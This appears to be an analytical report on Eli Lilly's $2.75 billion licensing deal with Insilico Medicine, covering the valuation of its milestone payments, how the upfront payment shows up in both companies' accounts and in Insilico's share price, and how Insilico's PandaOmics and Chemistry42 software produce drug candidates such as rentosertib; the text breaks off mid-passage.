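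A Phase 1 trial would be the first sign that Lilly means to develop the drug soon. It would also test the claim that the drug can be taken once a week, since researchers can measure its half-life in people within weeks of the first doses.

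## What the $2.75 billion is worth

Excluding royalties, the agreement is probably worth between $170 million and $280 million to Insilico in today's money. Lilly guaranteed $115 million of that. The rest is the estimated value of the milestone payments, which depends on assumptions about their undisclosed schedule. Even generous assumptions leave the total far below $2.75 billion.

### What the total includes

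Of the $2.75 billion, $115 million (4.2%) is upfront and about $2.635 billion is contingent. In the trade report *Lilly taps Insilico AI in $2.75B deal to expand pipeline options*, Sami (2026) instead wrote that Insilico could receive $2.75 billion in milestone payments on top of the $115 million, which would make the total $2.865 billion.

The $2.75 billion includes the upfront payment. Insilico Medicine wrote in its stock exchange filing that the milestones "could bring the total deal value to approximately USD2.75 billion", and Bloomberg's *Lilly, Insilico Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.75 Billion* (2026) counted it the same way. If the total excluded the upfront payment, the deal would have another $115 million of milestones, which would be worth only about $4 million today on the assumptions used below.

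### How companies arrange milestone payments

Contracts usually attach a separate sum to each step in a drug's development. Edwards's *Biopharma Milestone Payments* sorts the payments in 1,073 contracts signed since 1998. The payments cover IND filings, trial starts, applications for approval and approvals, often with separate sums for the United States, Europe and Japan.

Drugmakers differ in when they pay. In Edwards's data, Lilly paid on average 51% of its development and regulatory total at the first approval, the highest share among the 15 largest drugmakers. Johnson & Johnson paid the most at the start of Phase 3, about 30%. These contracts are old, but if Lilly still pays this way, Insilico will receive fairly little during the trials.

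Sales milestones come last and are usually the largest. In Goodwin's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), a law firm's survey of licensing deals, they made up a median of 64% of total deal value in 2025 for drugs that had not reached human trials, down from 73% in 2024. The median share for development milestones rose from 23% to 33%.

Buyers like to put money into sales milestones because they pay it only when the drug is already earning a lot. A large milestone also raises the deal's headline value at very little cost to the buyer.

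### A worked example

The standard way to value such a contract is to multiply each payment by the chance that it falls due, reduce it for the wait, and add up the results:

expected value = upfront payment + sum of (probability × payment ÷ (1 + *r*)^years)

Here *r* is the discount rate, the annual return the company could expect on money it had now. At a rate of 10%, $100 due in a year is worth $91 today, and $100 due in 12 years is worth $32.

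The following purely illustrative example assumes that 10% of the contingent value depends on development, 15% on regulators and 75% on sales. It also assumes that these portions have average chances of 30%, 7% and 3% of being paid, in years 3, 8 and 12 respectively.

| Milestones | Announced value | Chance | Expected payment | Year | Value today at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $264 million | 30% | $79 million | 3 | $59 million |
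| Regulatory | $395 million | 7% | $28 million | 8 | $13 million |
| Sales | $1,976 million | 3% | $59 million | 12 | $19 million |
| Total | $2,635 million | | $166 million | | $91 million |

Including the upfront payment, Insilico could expect about $281 million in total, worth about $206 million today. That $206 million is 7.5% of the headline value, and more than half of it is the money Lilly guaranteed.

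The development milestones make up a tenth of the contingent payments but 65% of their present value. A dollar of development milestones is worth about 23 cents today, a dollar of approval milestones about 3 cents, and a dollar of sales milestones about 1 cent. Lilly could have added $500 million in sales milestones to the announcement at an expected cost of less than $5 million. Moving $100 million from sales to development milestones would leave the headline total unchanged but give Insilico about $22 million more in present value.

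The result is an average over many possible outcomes, and Insilico is unlikely to receive exactly that amount. If the agreement covered one drug with a 7% chance of approval, Insilico would most likely collect a few development payments and then nothing. With five such drugs, each accounting for a fifth of the potential payments, the average would be the same, but the chance of at least one approval would be about 30% if each drug succeeded or failed independently of the others.

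### Whether the assumed chances are realistic

The best-known rates for each stage come from the 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues that Zhavoronkov cited in August. Paul had run Lilly's research laboratories. The trade association BIO published another set in 2021, covering drugs in human trials from 2011 to 2020.

| Step | Paul and colleagues | BIO |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical candidate to Phase 1 | 69% | not covered |
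| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 54% | 52% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 34% | 29% |
| Phase 3 to application | 70% | 58% |
| Application to approval | 91% | 91% |

Multiplying Paul's rates gives a preclinical candidate an 8% chance of approval. Using Paul's rate for the preclinical step and BIO's rates for the human trials gives about 5%. The assumed 7% falls between the two.

The 30% for development milestones is also reasonable. At Paul's rates, 69% of candidates start Phase 1, 37% start Phase 2 and 13% start Phase 3. If Lilly paid 20% of the development money at the start of Phase 1, 30% at the start of Phase 2 and 50% at the start of Phase 3, the average chance of payment, weighted by amount, would be 31%. Equal payments would raise it to 40%.

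The 3% estimate for sales milestones looks somewhat high. If 7% of drugs win approval, the estimate implies that approved drugs earn 43% of the sales milestone money. Most approved drugs never reach $1 billion in annual sales, and contracts often tie the largest payments to sales at or above that level. A successful weekly obesity pill might well pass it, but Insilico's would enter a crowded market. For an ordinary drug, 1.5% is easier to defend.

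All these rates start from a preclinical candidate, but some of Lilly's money is for research programs that may not have a molecule yet. By Paul's figures, only about half of such programs produce a candidate. The odds are worse for novel targets, which are proteins that no successful drug has acted on before. On its August earnings call, Insilico Medicine (2026) put the historical chance of getting from a novel target to an approved drug at less than 1%.

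Insilico's candidates may also have better odds than usual, because the company has reported 13 IND approvals and no failures at that step so far. If each candidate had a 30% chance of failing, 13 straight successes would happen about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 13 approvals may include different versions of one drug, such as oral and inhaled rentosertib, and a company can drop a weak candidate before it formally fails. Even a perfect record at this step would raise a drug's overall chance of success by only about 43%, since most drugs fail later, in human trials.

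### How the estimate changes with the assumptions

Each row below changes one part of the example and leaves the rest alone. The figures exclude the $115 million.

| Assumption | Expected payments | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $166 million | $91 million |
| Chances of 25%, 5% and 1.5% | $115 million | $68 million |
| No failures before Phase 1 | $237 million | $130 million |
| Half the milestones belong to research programs with no candidate yet | $125 million | $66 million |
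| Sales milestones are 66% of the contingent value | $197 million | $115 million |
| Payment in years 3, 12 and 16 | $166 million | $81 million |
| Discount rate of 15% | $166 million | $72 million |

The 66% comes from Goodwin's 2025 medians, excluding the upfront payment. The 2024 medians would give 76%, almost the same as the original example, so one year's change in market practice changes the estimate by about $24 million.

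The later dates fit IQVIA's median trial time, which would put a drug on the market around 2038. Using them lowers the estimate by only $10 million, since the late payments already had little present value.

Negotiators have long argued over the discount rate. Edwards writes that drugmakers once pushed for rates of 30% or more, arguing that small biotechnology companies find it expensive to raise money. A high rate makes late payments look nearly worthless, so the seller has less reason to bargain for them. Rates in negotiations later fell to the mid-teens, while drugmakers used 10% to 12% internally. At 30%, the contingent part of the example would be worth $42 million. That is too low because the probabilities in the formula already account for the risk of failure, and a rate that also includes it would count it twice.

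Using the lower chances and a 15% discount rate gives $55 million. Assuming no early failures and the smaller share for sales milestones gives $164 million. Adding the upfront payment to each gives the range of $170 million to $280 million, or 6% to 10% of the headline value.

One reason to lean toward the lower half is that Lilly controls the trials and already has its own GLP-1 pill. Published success rates include drugs that companies dropped for business reasons, but most of those companies did not own a close competitor to the drug they had licensed. *Empirical analysis report on licensing*, a study on the King's College London website, treats a license as a series of options, in which the partner that controls development can stop at each stage. After adjusting for success rates, the study found that this model helped explain how partners divide a drug's value.

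### What royalties could add

Insilico's usual royalty range, high single digits to the mid-teens, is higher than most for early-stage drugs. Goodwin found that the median early-stage contract in 2025 paid 4.5% in the lowest tier and 8% in the highest.

If a drug has a 7% chance of approval in year 8 and would then sell $1 billion a year for ten years, a 10% royalty would give Insilico an expected $70 million, worth about $20 million today. However, this average depends heavily on rare successes. A 1% chance of $10 billion in annual sales over the same ten years would be worth about $29 million. If those sales happened, Insilico would earn $1 billion a year, and its total royalties would exceed the entire contingent value before the end of the third year.

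Investors seem to have valued the agreement above this method's estimate. Even at the December offer price, the 15% jump in Insilico's shares would be worth about $260 million. But 15% was the morning's peak, and the company had released its annual results at the same time. Some investors may have been betting that Lilly's choice would bring in other customers, which would benefit Insilico even if every licensed drug failed.

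### How the upfront payment compares with other deals

Lilly's upfront payment is 4.2% of the deal's maximum value, which is ordinary for drugs that have not entered human trials. Goodwin's median for such deals was 3.7% in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2024. Servier, a French drugmaker, paid Insilico $32 million upfront, or 3.6%, in a cancer collaboration worth up to $888 million, according to pharmaphorum.

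Upfront shares are higher when deals for later-stage drugs are included, but they have been falling. An older STAT analysis of nearly 700 licensing deals found an average of 14%. J.P. Morgan's *Q2 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) shows that upfront cash peaked at 13% of announced value in 2019 and fell to 7% in 2023 through 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, it was 6% of $221.1 billion, according to J.P. Morgan (2026).

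Lilly's payment stands out more in dollars. According to J.P. Morgan, the median upfront payment in large drugmakers' preclinical deals, including any purchase of shares, was $45 million in 2024, $75 million in 2025 and $40 million in the first half of 2026. J.P. Morgan's *Q1 2026 Biopharma Licensing and Venture Report* (2026) had put it at $80 million for the first quarter, so the median swings widely from one quarter to the next. Lilly paid between one and a half and three times these amounts, which must be partly because it bought several drugs and a research program, while many of the other deals probably covered a single drug.

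A big upfront payment is some evidence that a drug will win approval. In Vivo's *Up-Front Deal Value Doesn't Reflect Peak Commercial Potential* found that approval rates rose with upfront payments in older licensing deals, but peak sales did not. This suggests that buyers are better at judging whether a drug will work than how well it will sell, which is a poor sign for the sales milestones that probably make up most of Insilico's contingent payments.

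### How much milestone money companies end up paying

The best data come from SRS Acquiom, which represents the former shareholders of acquired businesses and tracks what buyers owe them. Its figures cover acquisitions rather than licenses, but the milestones are similar.

BioSpace's *Just 9.5% of Life Sciences M&A Milestones Have Been Paid Since 2008* reports the most quoted result, that buyers had paid $9 billion of a possible $95.1 billion. This figure is misleading because much of the remaining money was not yet due, and the total includes deals for makers of devices and diagnostics. In drug deals alone, buyers had paid 19% of the money due by mid-2025, or $6.5 billion of $34.8 billion.

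The 128 drug deals with at least one milestone due had 609 milestone events among them, according to Fierce Biotech's *Average biopharma biobucks decline, while upfront deal payments rise*. Sellers collected on 136 events (22%) and missed 443, and 30 were still pending. They had received no milestone payments in 45% of the deals and at least three-quarters of the possible total in 5%. Of the 136 payments, 56 came in the first two years and only eight after more than seven years.

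Sellers achieve a smaller share of milestones as drugs move through trials. Born2Invest's *Biotechs receive one-third of the milestone payments provided for in licensing agreements* reported that, in SRS Acquiom data from 2019, sellers achieved 60% of preclinical milestones, 44% of those in Phase 1, 30% in Phase 2 and 29% in Phase 3. By mid-2025, buyers had paid $1.5 billion for late-stage trial results, and sellers had missed out on $12.1 billion.

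At 19%, Insilico would receive about $500 million of its $2,635 million, three times the amount in the worked example. That is almost certainly too optimistic. The drug companies that were sold between mid-2023 and mid-2025 received an average of $386 million upfront and could earn $437 million more, so buyers paid nearly half the total at the start. They would have been very unlikely to pay that share upfront for drugs as early in development as Insilico's. Lilly's agreement puts far more of its value in distant payments, and a count of milestones already due leaves out those many years away.

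The original contract doesn't always determine the final amount either. BioSpace reported disputes over 31% of these payments, up from 28% two years earlier, mostly because the parties had reopened the terms after closing. A seller that misses early milestones may ask for more if the drug later does well, according to Fierce Biotech.

### Insilico's own record

Liu told investors in August that Insilico had realized $308 million from its partnerships by June 30, 2026. The company had announced 16 significant deals since 2021, worth up to about $11 billion in total. The $308 million, which includes upfront payments, is 2.8% of that total. More than $10 billion in milestones was still outstanding, about a quarter of it from Lilly.

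This low percentage is weak evidence of how the drugs are doing, because many of the deals are new. Insilico signed nine of the 16 deals in 2026, and those nine account for $7.3 billion. It announced the Takeda deal in July, after the cutoff for the $308 million. Partners that signed this year have had little time to start a trial or bring a drug to market.

Excluding the 2026 deals gives a fairer comparison, but only an upper limit on the share Insilico has realized. The seven older deals were worth up to about $3.7 billion. Even if they had produced all $308 million, Insilico would have realized 8.3% of that amount. The true share must be lower, since upfront payments from new deals drove most of the revenue growth in the first half of 2026. Determining how much of Lilly's $115 million is in that revenue would require the company's accounts.

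Nearly all the milestones Insilico has reached are early ones. Its interim report lists a preclinical candidate for Hisun Pharmaceutical, eight months after the collaboration began, and the first human doses of drugs partnered with Stemline, TaiGen and Hygtia. Most candidates succeed at these steps, and the payments for them are normally small. Insilico has yet to show that it can collect a large payment for a Phase 3 trial or an approval.

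Two of Insilico's newer deals show that a larger headline value does not always mean more money in the near term. SK Biopharmaceuticals could pay up to $18 million in upfront and near-term payments under a deal with a headline value of more than $2.5 billion. Takeda's deal has a headline value of about $600 million but offers about $60 million in the near term. SK's deal has about the same headline value as Lilly's, but Lilly's upfront payment alone is more than six times SK's $18 million maximum.

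### Why a buyer and a seller would accept these terms

The structure limits Lilly's loss on each failure because Lilly pays the money beyond the upfront payment only as results come in. If it had paid the full $206 million from the worked example at signing and every drug had failed in Phase 1, it would have lost $91 million more than the upfront payment. According to Born2Invest, Don Morrissey of SRS Acquiom said drugmakers would rather make four milestone-heavy deals, knowing that one will succeed, than try to pick the winner in advance.

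Milestone payments can also settle a disagreement about a drug's chances. If, for example, Insilico puts the chance of approval at 15% and Lilly puts it at 5%, a $400 million payment on approval is worth $60 million to Insilico before discounting, but by Lilly's estimate costs it only $20 million on average. Both would rather add that payment than split the difference in cash. Insilico also knows more about its molecules than any buyer can learn in a few months, so its willingness to wait for the money gives Lilly some assurance that it isn't hiding a problem.

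In exchange, Insilico carries risk that Lilly could bear more easily. Lilly has many drugs in development, so the failure of one barely affects it. A small company that counts on milestone payments can run out of money. Bristol-Myers Squibb's deal with the gene therapy company UniQure, for example, was reported as worth a billion dollars, but Bristol-Myers paid just $50 million in cash upfront. Eighteen months later, UniQure was laying off about a quarter of its staff and running short of cash, according to STAT.

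Insilico is in a safer position because it had $585 million in cash and similar holdings at the end of June 2026, so it does not need the milestones to survive. It also avoids paying for human trials of the licensed drugs and can spend the $115 million on candidates it still owns. Edwards suggests thinking of development milestones as a part of the upfront payment that the buyer holds back until the drug reaches the agreed step.

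Insilico could instead have kept the drugs and sold them later. Zhavoronkov told investors that the company could probably earn more in the short term by selling early, but sometimes prefers to wait until a drug has better data and several bidders. Closing a deal usually takes six to nine months from the first presentation.

J.P. Morgan's medians give a rough idea of whether a company earns more by waiting to sell a drug. On Paul's rates, 37% of preclinical candidates reach Phase 2. Large drugmakers paid a median of $180 million upfront for a Phase 2 drug in 2025, so a preclinical candidate's chance of getting there was worth about $67 million, slightly less than the $75 million median for selling it immediately. In the first half of 2026 the Phase 2 median rose to $363 million, making that chance worth about $135 million, compared with $40 million for an immediate sale. The 2026 figures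 come from few deals, and the calculation ignores trial costs and years of delay. Buyers also choose the most promising Phase 2 drugs, so a typical one would bring in less than the median. On these numbers, Insilico did well to get $115 million when it did, unless one of the drugs turns out to be exceptional.

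## The upfront payment in the companies' accounts

Insilico would almost certainly have lost money in the first half of 2026 without Lilly's $115 million upfront payment. Neither company reports the payment as a separate item, and it is too small to pick out in Lilly's accounts. Insilico's totals are detailed enough to narrow down how much of the payment it has counted as revenue so far.

### Insilico's first half of 2026

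Insilico Medicine published its interim results on August 26, 2026. The figures are unaudited, though the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed them.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.5 million | $106.3 million |
| Revenue from US customers | $21.9 million | $95.9 million |
| Research and development costs | $35.6 million | $49.3 million |
| Net profit or loss | $19.2 million loss | $35.5 million profit |
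| Cash flow from operations | $36.8 million out | $79.0 million in |

Drug discovery brought in 97% of the revenue, and Insilico attributed the increase mainly to upfront payments. The gross margin was 90% because handing over an existing molecule costs little. Insilico's selling costs more than doubled to $6.4 million, partly because it paid bonuses to the team that negotiated the deals. Interest on its bank deposits added $7.8 million, more than a fifth of the net profit.

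### Why revenue can lag behind cash

Under international accounting rules, a company books revenue when it delivers what it promised, which may be well after the customer pays. Suppose a drugmaker pays $100 million upfront for a molecule and two years of joint research, and the seller judges that $80 million is for the molecule. The seller books the $80 million as it transfers the molecule, with its data and samples, and the other $20 million gradually as its scientists do the research.

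Until then, the seller records the unearned part on its balance sheet as a contract liability. A large contract liability is usually good news, because the seller normally owes work rather than cash and will later report the money it already has as revenue.

Insilico's contract liabilities rose from $2.1 million at the end of 2025 to $29.2 million at the end of June 2026. The company booked 99.5% of its first-half revenue "over time", meaning as the work progressed. Insilico said that revenue from upfront payments depends partly on how quickly it hands over the licensed drugs.

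### How much of the revenue came from Lilly

Insilico's revenue tables group customers by country without naming them. Lilly is based in Indiana, so its payments should fall under the United States, which makes the $95.9 million of US revenue an upper limit on what Insilico recorded from Lilly. The limit would hold even if Insilico had signed with one of Lilly's foreign subsidiaries, because revenue from all other countries came to only $10.4 million.

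Insilico's $29.2 million of contract liabilities must include any part of the $115 million that Lilly had paid but Insilico had not yet booked as revenue. If Lilly had paid in full by the end of June, Insilico had therefore booked at least $85.8 million of it.

Lilly had probably paid the upfront payment in full. Insilico normally gives customers 30 to 60 days to pay, the agreement was three months old, and all of Insilico's customers together owed it only $4.5 million. Revenue plus the rise in contract liabilities also comes to about $133 million, which is enough to include the whole payment. However, the companies have not published the payment date, and the contract could have split the payment into installments. In that case, the lower limit would not hold.

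Other American customers account for some of the $95.9 million. In February, the first patient received a cancer drug that Insilico had licensed to Stemline, an American subsidiary of the Italian drugmaker Menarini. This triggered a $5 million payment, according to Insilico Medicine's *Commercialization Roadmap Validated with Three-digit Million-dollar Revenue* (2026). If Insilico booked that money in the same half-year, at most about $91 million could have come from Lilly. The best estimate is therefore that Insilico booked $86 million to $91 million of the upfront payment, or 75% to 79% of it.

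A simpler, lower estimate of the revenue from Lilly is $74 million, the increase in US revenue from a year earlier. This assumes that the other American customers paid as much as they had in early 2025, and income from licensing deals is rarely that steady.

The speed of booking also hints at the undisclosed split of the $115 million between the existing drugs and the joint research. Research on new targets takes years, so if Insilico booked about three quarters of the payment within three months, most of that was probably for molecules it already had. At most a quarter would then be for future research, and possibly less, since some of the unbooked money may be for drugs that Insilico had not finished handing over.

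### The results without Lilly

If Insilico booked at least $86 million from Lilly's upfront payment, its other revenue was at most about $20 million, down from $27.5 million a year earlier. Without the deal, it would have lost at least $50 million if its costs had stayed the same. The loss would have been a little smaller than that calculation gives, because Insilico would have paid lower bonuses and spent nothing on the handover.

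Without the $115 million, Insilico's $79.0 million cash inflow for the half would have been an outflow of $36 million, almost the same as the year before. The outflow would have been larger still if Insilico had not collected roughly $17 million more of its customers' older bills than it added in new ones.

Insilico's revenue fell 34% in the year before the deal, from $85.8 million in 2024 to $56.2 million in 2025. *Insilico revenue soars* (Wen, 2026) attributes the drop to the absence of any big licensing deals. The net loss grew from $17.1 million to $352 million, but the 2025 figure makes the business look worse than it was. Insilico had counted its early investors' preferred shares as a liability, and their value rose with the share price until they became ordinary shares at the listing. This revaluation probably explains most of the 2025 loss, and it can't happen again now that the shares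 have converted.

Insilico is open about the uneven revenue. Its interim report describes a project-based business with "no guarantee or clear visibility on future revenue generation".

### Management's case for steadier income

In its August press release, Insilico said it was shifting from single licenses to "repeated collaborations and in-depth co-development", with Lilly as the main example. It also cited China Medical System, a drug company that signed a research deal worth tens of millions of yuan in February and another worth up to 1.2 billion yuan (about $170 million) in June. Qilu Pharmaceutical moved from using Insilico's software to joint research. Insilico also said in its interim report that milestone payments from existing partners make its revenue more predictable.

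The milestone payments are still too small to steady Insilico's income much. The $5 million from Stemline was less than 5% of first-half revenue, and Insilico would need 17 such payments to replace what it booked from Lilly. A returning customer does not bring steady income either if each new contract pays most of its guaranteed money at the start.

The new contracts are a better argument. Contract liabilities of $29.2 million, plus the near-term payments that Takeda and SK Biopharmaceuticals could make, total about $107 million, roughly the same as first-half revenue. But some of the SK payments may already be in the contract liabilities, and some of the rest depends on reaching early milestones. Insilico will also probably need more than six months to book it all as revenue.

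Insilico's revenue is unlikely to fall back to its 2025 level immediately, but another half-year like the first would probably require another large upfront payment. The company can afford to wait for one, because its $585 million in cash and investments would cover more than five years of outflows at the underlying first-half rate, although the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will increase spending.

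### The charge in Lilly's accounts

Insilico spreads the payment over time in its accounts, but Lilly probably had to expense most of it immediately. Under American accounting rules, a company that buys an unapproved drug without buying a whole business records the price as an expense if the compound has no alternative future use. Most experimental drugs have none, because a molecule that fails in trials is usually worthless. Lilly reports this expense as acquired in-process research and development, separately from its own research costs.

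In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Eli Lilly reported $584 million of these charges. It attributed the much larger charge a year earlier mainly to the purchase of a cancer program from Scorpion Therapeutics, but gave no breakdown for 2026. Insilico announced its agreement two days before the quarter ended, so the $584 million could include the $115 million, which would be about a fifth of it.

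In March, Lilly bought Ventyx Biosciences for about $1.1 billion, but because this counted as buying a business, Lilly recorded Ventyx's experimental drugs as a $977 million asset, not an expense. The $584 million expense must therefore have come from other deals. The Insilico license is the right size and type to be one of them, but this is weak evidence because Lilly signs many licenses.

If the payment became due in April or later, it would be even harder to see. Eli Lilly's *Lilly reports second-quarter 2026 financial results, raises full-year guidance* (2026) gives the second-quarter charge as $2.8 billion, mainly for the purchases of Orna Therapeutics and Ajax Therapeutics. The Insilico payment would be about 4% of that. Lilly may also have recorded the part that pays for joint research as an ordinary research cost, on a different line of the accounts.

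The $115 million upfront payment is small compared with Lilly's research budget. Lilly spent $3.5 billion on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, $3.8 billion in the second and $4.2 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is from Who Reports Today's *Eli Lilly (LLY) earnings date & Q3 2026 results* (2026). The payment equals 1% of the nine-month total, and 9% of the $1.27 billion Lilly spent in the first quarter on drugs up to and including Phase 2. Lilly's first-quarter revenue was $19.8 billion, or about $115 million every 12 hours.

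Lilly's later payments to Insilico will be just as hard to find. Lilly also expenses milestone payments that fall due before a drug's approval, recording them when the milestone is reached. A payment of $10 million or $20 million for the start of a Phase 1 trial would be hard to pick out among charges of this size. Insilico is much more likely to announce it, as it did with the $5 million from Stemline.

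### Insilico's share price

Insilico's shares rose 13.7% on Friday, March 27, to close at HK$57.20, according to RTTNews' *Insilico Medicine Strikes $2.75 Bln AI Drug Discovery Deal With Eli Lilly* (2026). The deal was announced that Sunday, along with Insilico's annual results. Investors may have been buying ahead of the results, or some may have heard that a deal was close.

On Monday, March 30, the shares rose as much as another 15%, to around HK$66. Bloomberg Law called it their strongest intraday rally in nearly two months, so moves of this size were not unusual for the stock. The company was worth about $4.2 billion at Friday's closing price, so a 15% rise added roughly $630 million, more than five times the upfront payment and over twice the top of the estimated range for the agreement's present value excluding royalties.

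Most of that gain soon disappeared. On April 14 the shares closed at HK$60.35, only 5.5% above their price before the announcement. If nothing else had moved the shares in those two weeks, the lasting gain would be about $230 million. That is much closer to what the payments are probably worth, although two weeks of trading in such a volatile stock is weak evidence.

By July, Wen put Insilico's market value at about HK$26.5 billion ($3.4 billion), or roughly HK$46 a share. That was 24% below the April price and 20% below the price before the deal. Company news does not easily explain the fall. Since April, Insilico had signed the SK and Takeda deals, started its Phase 3 trial and forecast a first-half profit. A general decline in AI or biotechnology shares would explain it better, as would sales by early shareholders, since the cornerstone investors' commitment not to sell expired at the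 end of June.

The shares rose again on September 21, for a clearer reason. Insilico had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to develop AI models for biology, as Yicai Global's *Insilico Jumps After Signing Deal to Develop Biology AI Models* (2026) reported.

Even at July's lower price, the shares were worth nearly twice the HK$24.05 that investors had paid in the December offering. If Lilly had kept all its shares, its stake of about $5 million would have been worth around $9.5 million, a paper gain equal to about 4% of the upfront payment.

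## How Insilico's software and laboratories produce a drug candidate

Most of Lilly's upfront payment was probably for molecules that Insilico had already made. Software designs these molecules, Insilico's scientists choose which designs to make, and outside laboratories do much of the making and testing. Insilico probably reaches a preclinical candidate two to three times as fast as large drugmakers traditionally have. It is hard to tell how much of that speed comes from the software, because most of Insilico's programs start from targets that other companies already know well, and laboratory work takes far longer than computing.

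| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| PandaOmics ranks targets | Patient data, publications, grant and trial records | A ranked list of possible targets |
| Scientists choose a target | The ranked list and laboratory checks | One target |
| Chemistry42 designs molecules | The target's structure or a known drug, plus a list of requirements | Up to thousands of scored designs |
| Chemists choose designs | The best-scoring designs | Up to about 20 molecules to make |
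| Laboratories make and test them | The chosen designs | Measurements of potency, absorption and safety |

The team uses the measurements to guide the next round of design and repeats the cycle until it has a preclinical candidate. When a partner such as Lilly has already chosen the target, the work can start with Chemistry42.

### Ranking targets with PandaOmics

PandaOmics starts with omics data, which are measurements of thousands of genes or proteins at once. It compares tissue from patients with healthy tissue to find genes that are unusually active or inactive in a disease, and combines the results with published research. On its website, Insilico Medicine lists 1.3 million disease-specific samples, 47 million publications, 5.5 million patents and 3.2 million research grants in PandaOmics's database. The software produces a ranked list of genes, each of which carries the instructions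 for a protein. According to the technical paper *PandaOmics* (2024), it proposes new targets and new uses for known ones.

The scoring combines many models. In *AI-Driven Drug Target Screening Platform Identified Oncogene CACNA2D1 Activated by Enhancer Infestation*, a study of a cancer of the upper throat, 23 models each scored every gene from 0 to 1, and all counted equally. One method takes a random walk through a network that links genes to diseases and other biological data, starting at the disease and repeatedly moving to a random neighbor. The genes it reaches most often score highest, because many short paths connect them to the disease. Another method puts the known links between genes and diseases in a table and uses patterns among them to predict the missing links, much as a streaming service predicts which films a customer will like.

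Some of the scores measure attention more than biology. *Identification of Therapeutic Targets for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Using PandaOmics* lists scores for financial interest and the views of prominent researchers, as well as for gene activity and published text. The first two can help a company find a target that will attract money, but they may also favor fashionable genes. PandaOmics partly corrects for this by adjusting for a gene's number of connections, which is higher for heavily studied genes.

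Insilico tested the models by training them on data from before a certain date, then checking whether they could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) calls this test a "time machine". Success shows that the software can predict which targets companies will pursue, but it is weaker evidence that those targets will lead to working drugs, because most drugs in development fail.

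Scientists can filter the final list, for example to keep only proteins that a small molecule can reach, or only those that few companies have tried to target.

### Designing molecules with Chemistry42

Insilico launched Chemistry42 in 2020. *Chemistry42* (Ivanenkov, Polykovskiy and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Insilico employees, describes how the software works. The user starts from the three-dimensional structure of the target or from a molecule that already acts on it. A user who starts from a structure picks the pocket in the protein where the drug should sit and can specify which contacts the drug should make there. The user also sets acceptable ranges for the drug's chemical properties.

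More than 40 generative models then propose molecules in parallel. Some write a molecule as a string of characters, much as a language model writes a sentence. Others build it as a network of atoms and bonds or as a three-dimensional structure.

Chemistry42 checks each design for safety, ease of synthesis and binding. It applies more than 460 rules to remove molecules with unstable, reactive or potentially toxic parts. These rules catch familiar problems but can't show that a new molecule is safe. To estimate how easy a design is to make, the software cuts it into fragments and compares them with about 200,000 common building blocks that chemists can buy. It also works out the shapes the molecule can take, tests whether any of them fits the pocket, and estimates how tightly the molecule would bind.

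The binding estimate is an energy, Δ*G*, in kilocalories per mole. Chemists can convert it to a dissociation constant, *K*d, the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the target:

Δ*G* = *RT* ln *K*d

Here *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. A lower *K*d means tighter binding. At room temperature, a difference of 1.4 kilocalories per mole changes *K*d tenfold. Laboratories still have to measure binding partly because an error of that size could make a molecule look ten times as potent as it is.

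The scores go back to the generative models, which adjust to produce more designs like the high-scoring ones. This method is called reinforcement learning. A run takes between 2 and 72 hours, according to Insilico's earlier account, *From Paper to Industrial-scale Platform*. Ivanenkov and colleagues estimate that a user of ordinary skill gets one to five molecules worth making from a first run, while an expert gets 10 to 20. The result therefore depends partly on how well a chemist sets up the problem.

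### Two early tests of the design software

Ivanenkov and colleagues report tests on DDR1 and CDK20, two kinases, which are enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them. The DDR1 test used a 2018 predecessor of Chemistry42, which learned from known DDR1 inhibitors. Chemists chose six designs to make from 40 picked at random after filtering. CDK20 had no known inhibitors or experimental structure, so Insilico used a structure predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Chemistry42 produced 8,918 designs. Chemists narrowed them to 54, partly by looking at how each one fit in the protein's binding pocket, and then to seven.

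| | DDR1 | CDK20 |
|---|---|---|
| Known inhibitors to learn from | Yes | No |
| Molecules made in the first round | 6 | 7 |
| Active molecules in the first round | 4 | 1 |
| Best result in the first round | 10 nanomolar | 8,900 nanomolar |

The results are concentrations, so a lower number means a more potent compound. The DDR1 figure is the concentration that halves the enzyme's activity and the CDK20 figure is a *K*d, so they aren't exactly comparable, but that difference is too small to explain a nearly 900-fold gap. The newer software produced the weaker result, so the most likely explanation is that chemists knew much more about DDR1 than about CDK20.

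Insilico then made six more molecules against CDK20 with the same core as the one active molecule. The best had a *K*d of 210 nanomolar, a 42-fold improvement. The software therefore helped even with an unfamiliar target, but it needed a laboratory result to work from.

### From TNIK to rentosertib

Insilico used the whole process to discover rentosertib, its most advanced drug. Ren and colleagues wanted a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. They entered data from IPF patients' tissue into PandaOmics and limited the search to kinases, which drugmakers have long experience in blocking. Only about 500 of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes encode kinases, so this limit alone removed more than 97% of the possible targets. The team also filtered for novelty and for proteins that small molecules can reach, and a kinase called TNIK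 ranked first.

Nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF, but researchers had linked it to several signals that drive scarring. They had also long investigated it as a cancer target, as Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* acknowledges. An existing TNIK inhibitor, KY-05009, had blocked a change in lung cancer cells that also contributes to fibrosis. PandaOmics connected evidence that was already available, and a specialist might have made the same connection. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* likewise treats the program as a success for AI on a "well-characterized target".

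The team also checked data on individual lung cells. In IPF patients, the TNIK gene was more active than normal in three cell types, including myofibroblasts, the cells that produce scar tissue.

Other researchers had already published crystal structures of TNIK bound to two early inhibitors, which gave Chemistry42 a good starting point. Ren and colleagues targeted the pocket where TNIK holds ATP, which supplies its phosphate groups. Many kinases have a similar pocket, and a drug that blocked them all would probably cause side effects. The team therefore asked for molecules that would also reach deep into a space at the back of the pocket that varies more between kinases and that the two early inhibitors had not filled.

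Thirty generative models designed molecules and exchanged their designs and scores. Chemists chose molecules that looked new and easy to make, and laboratory tests measured how well each one blocked TNIK.

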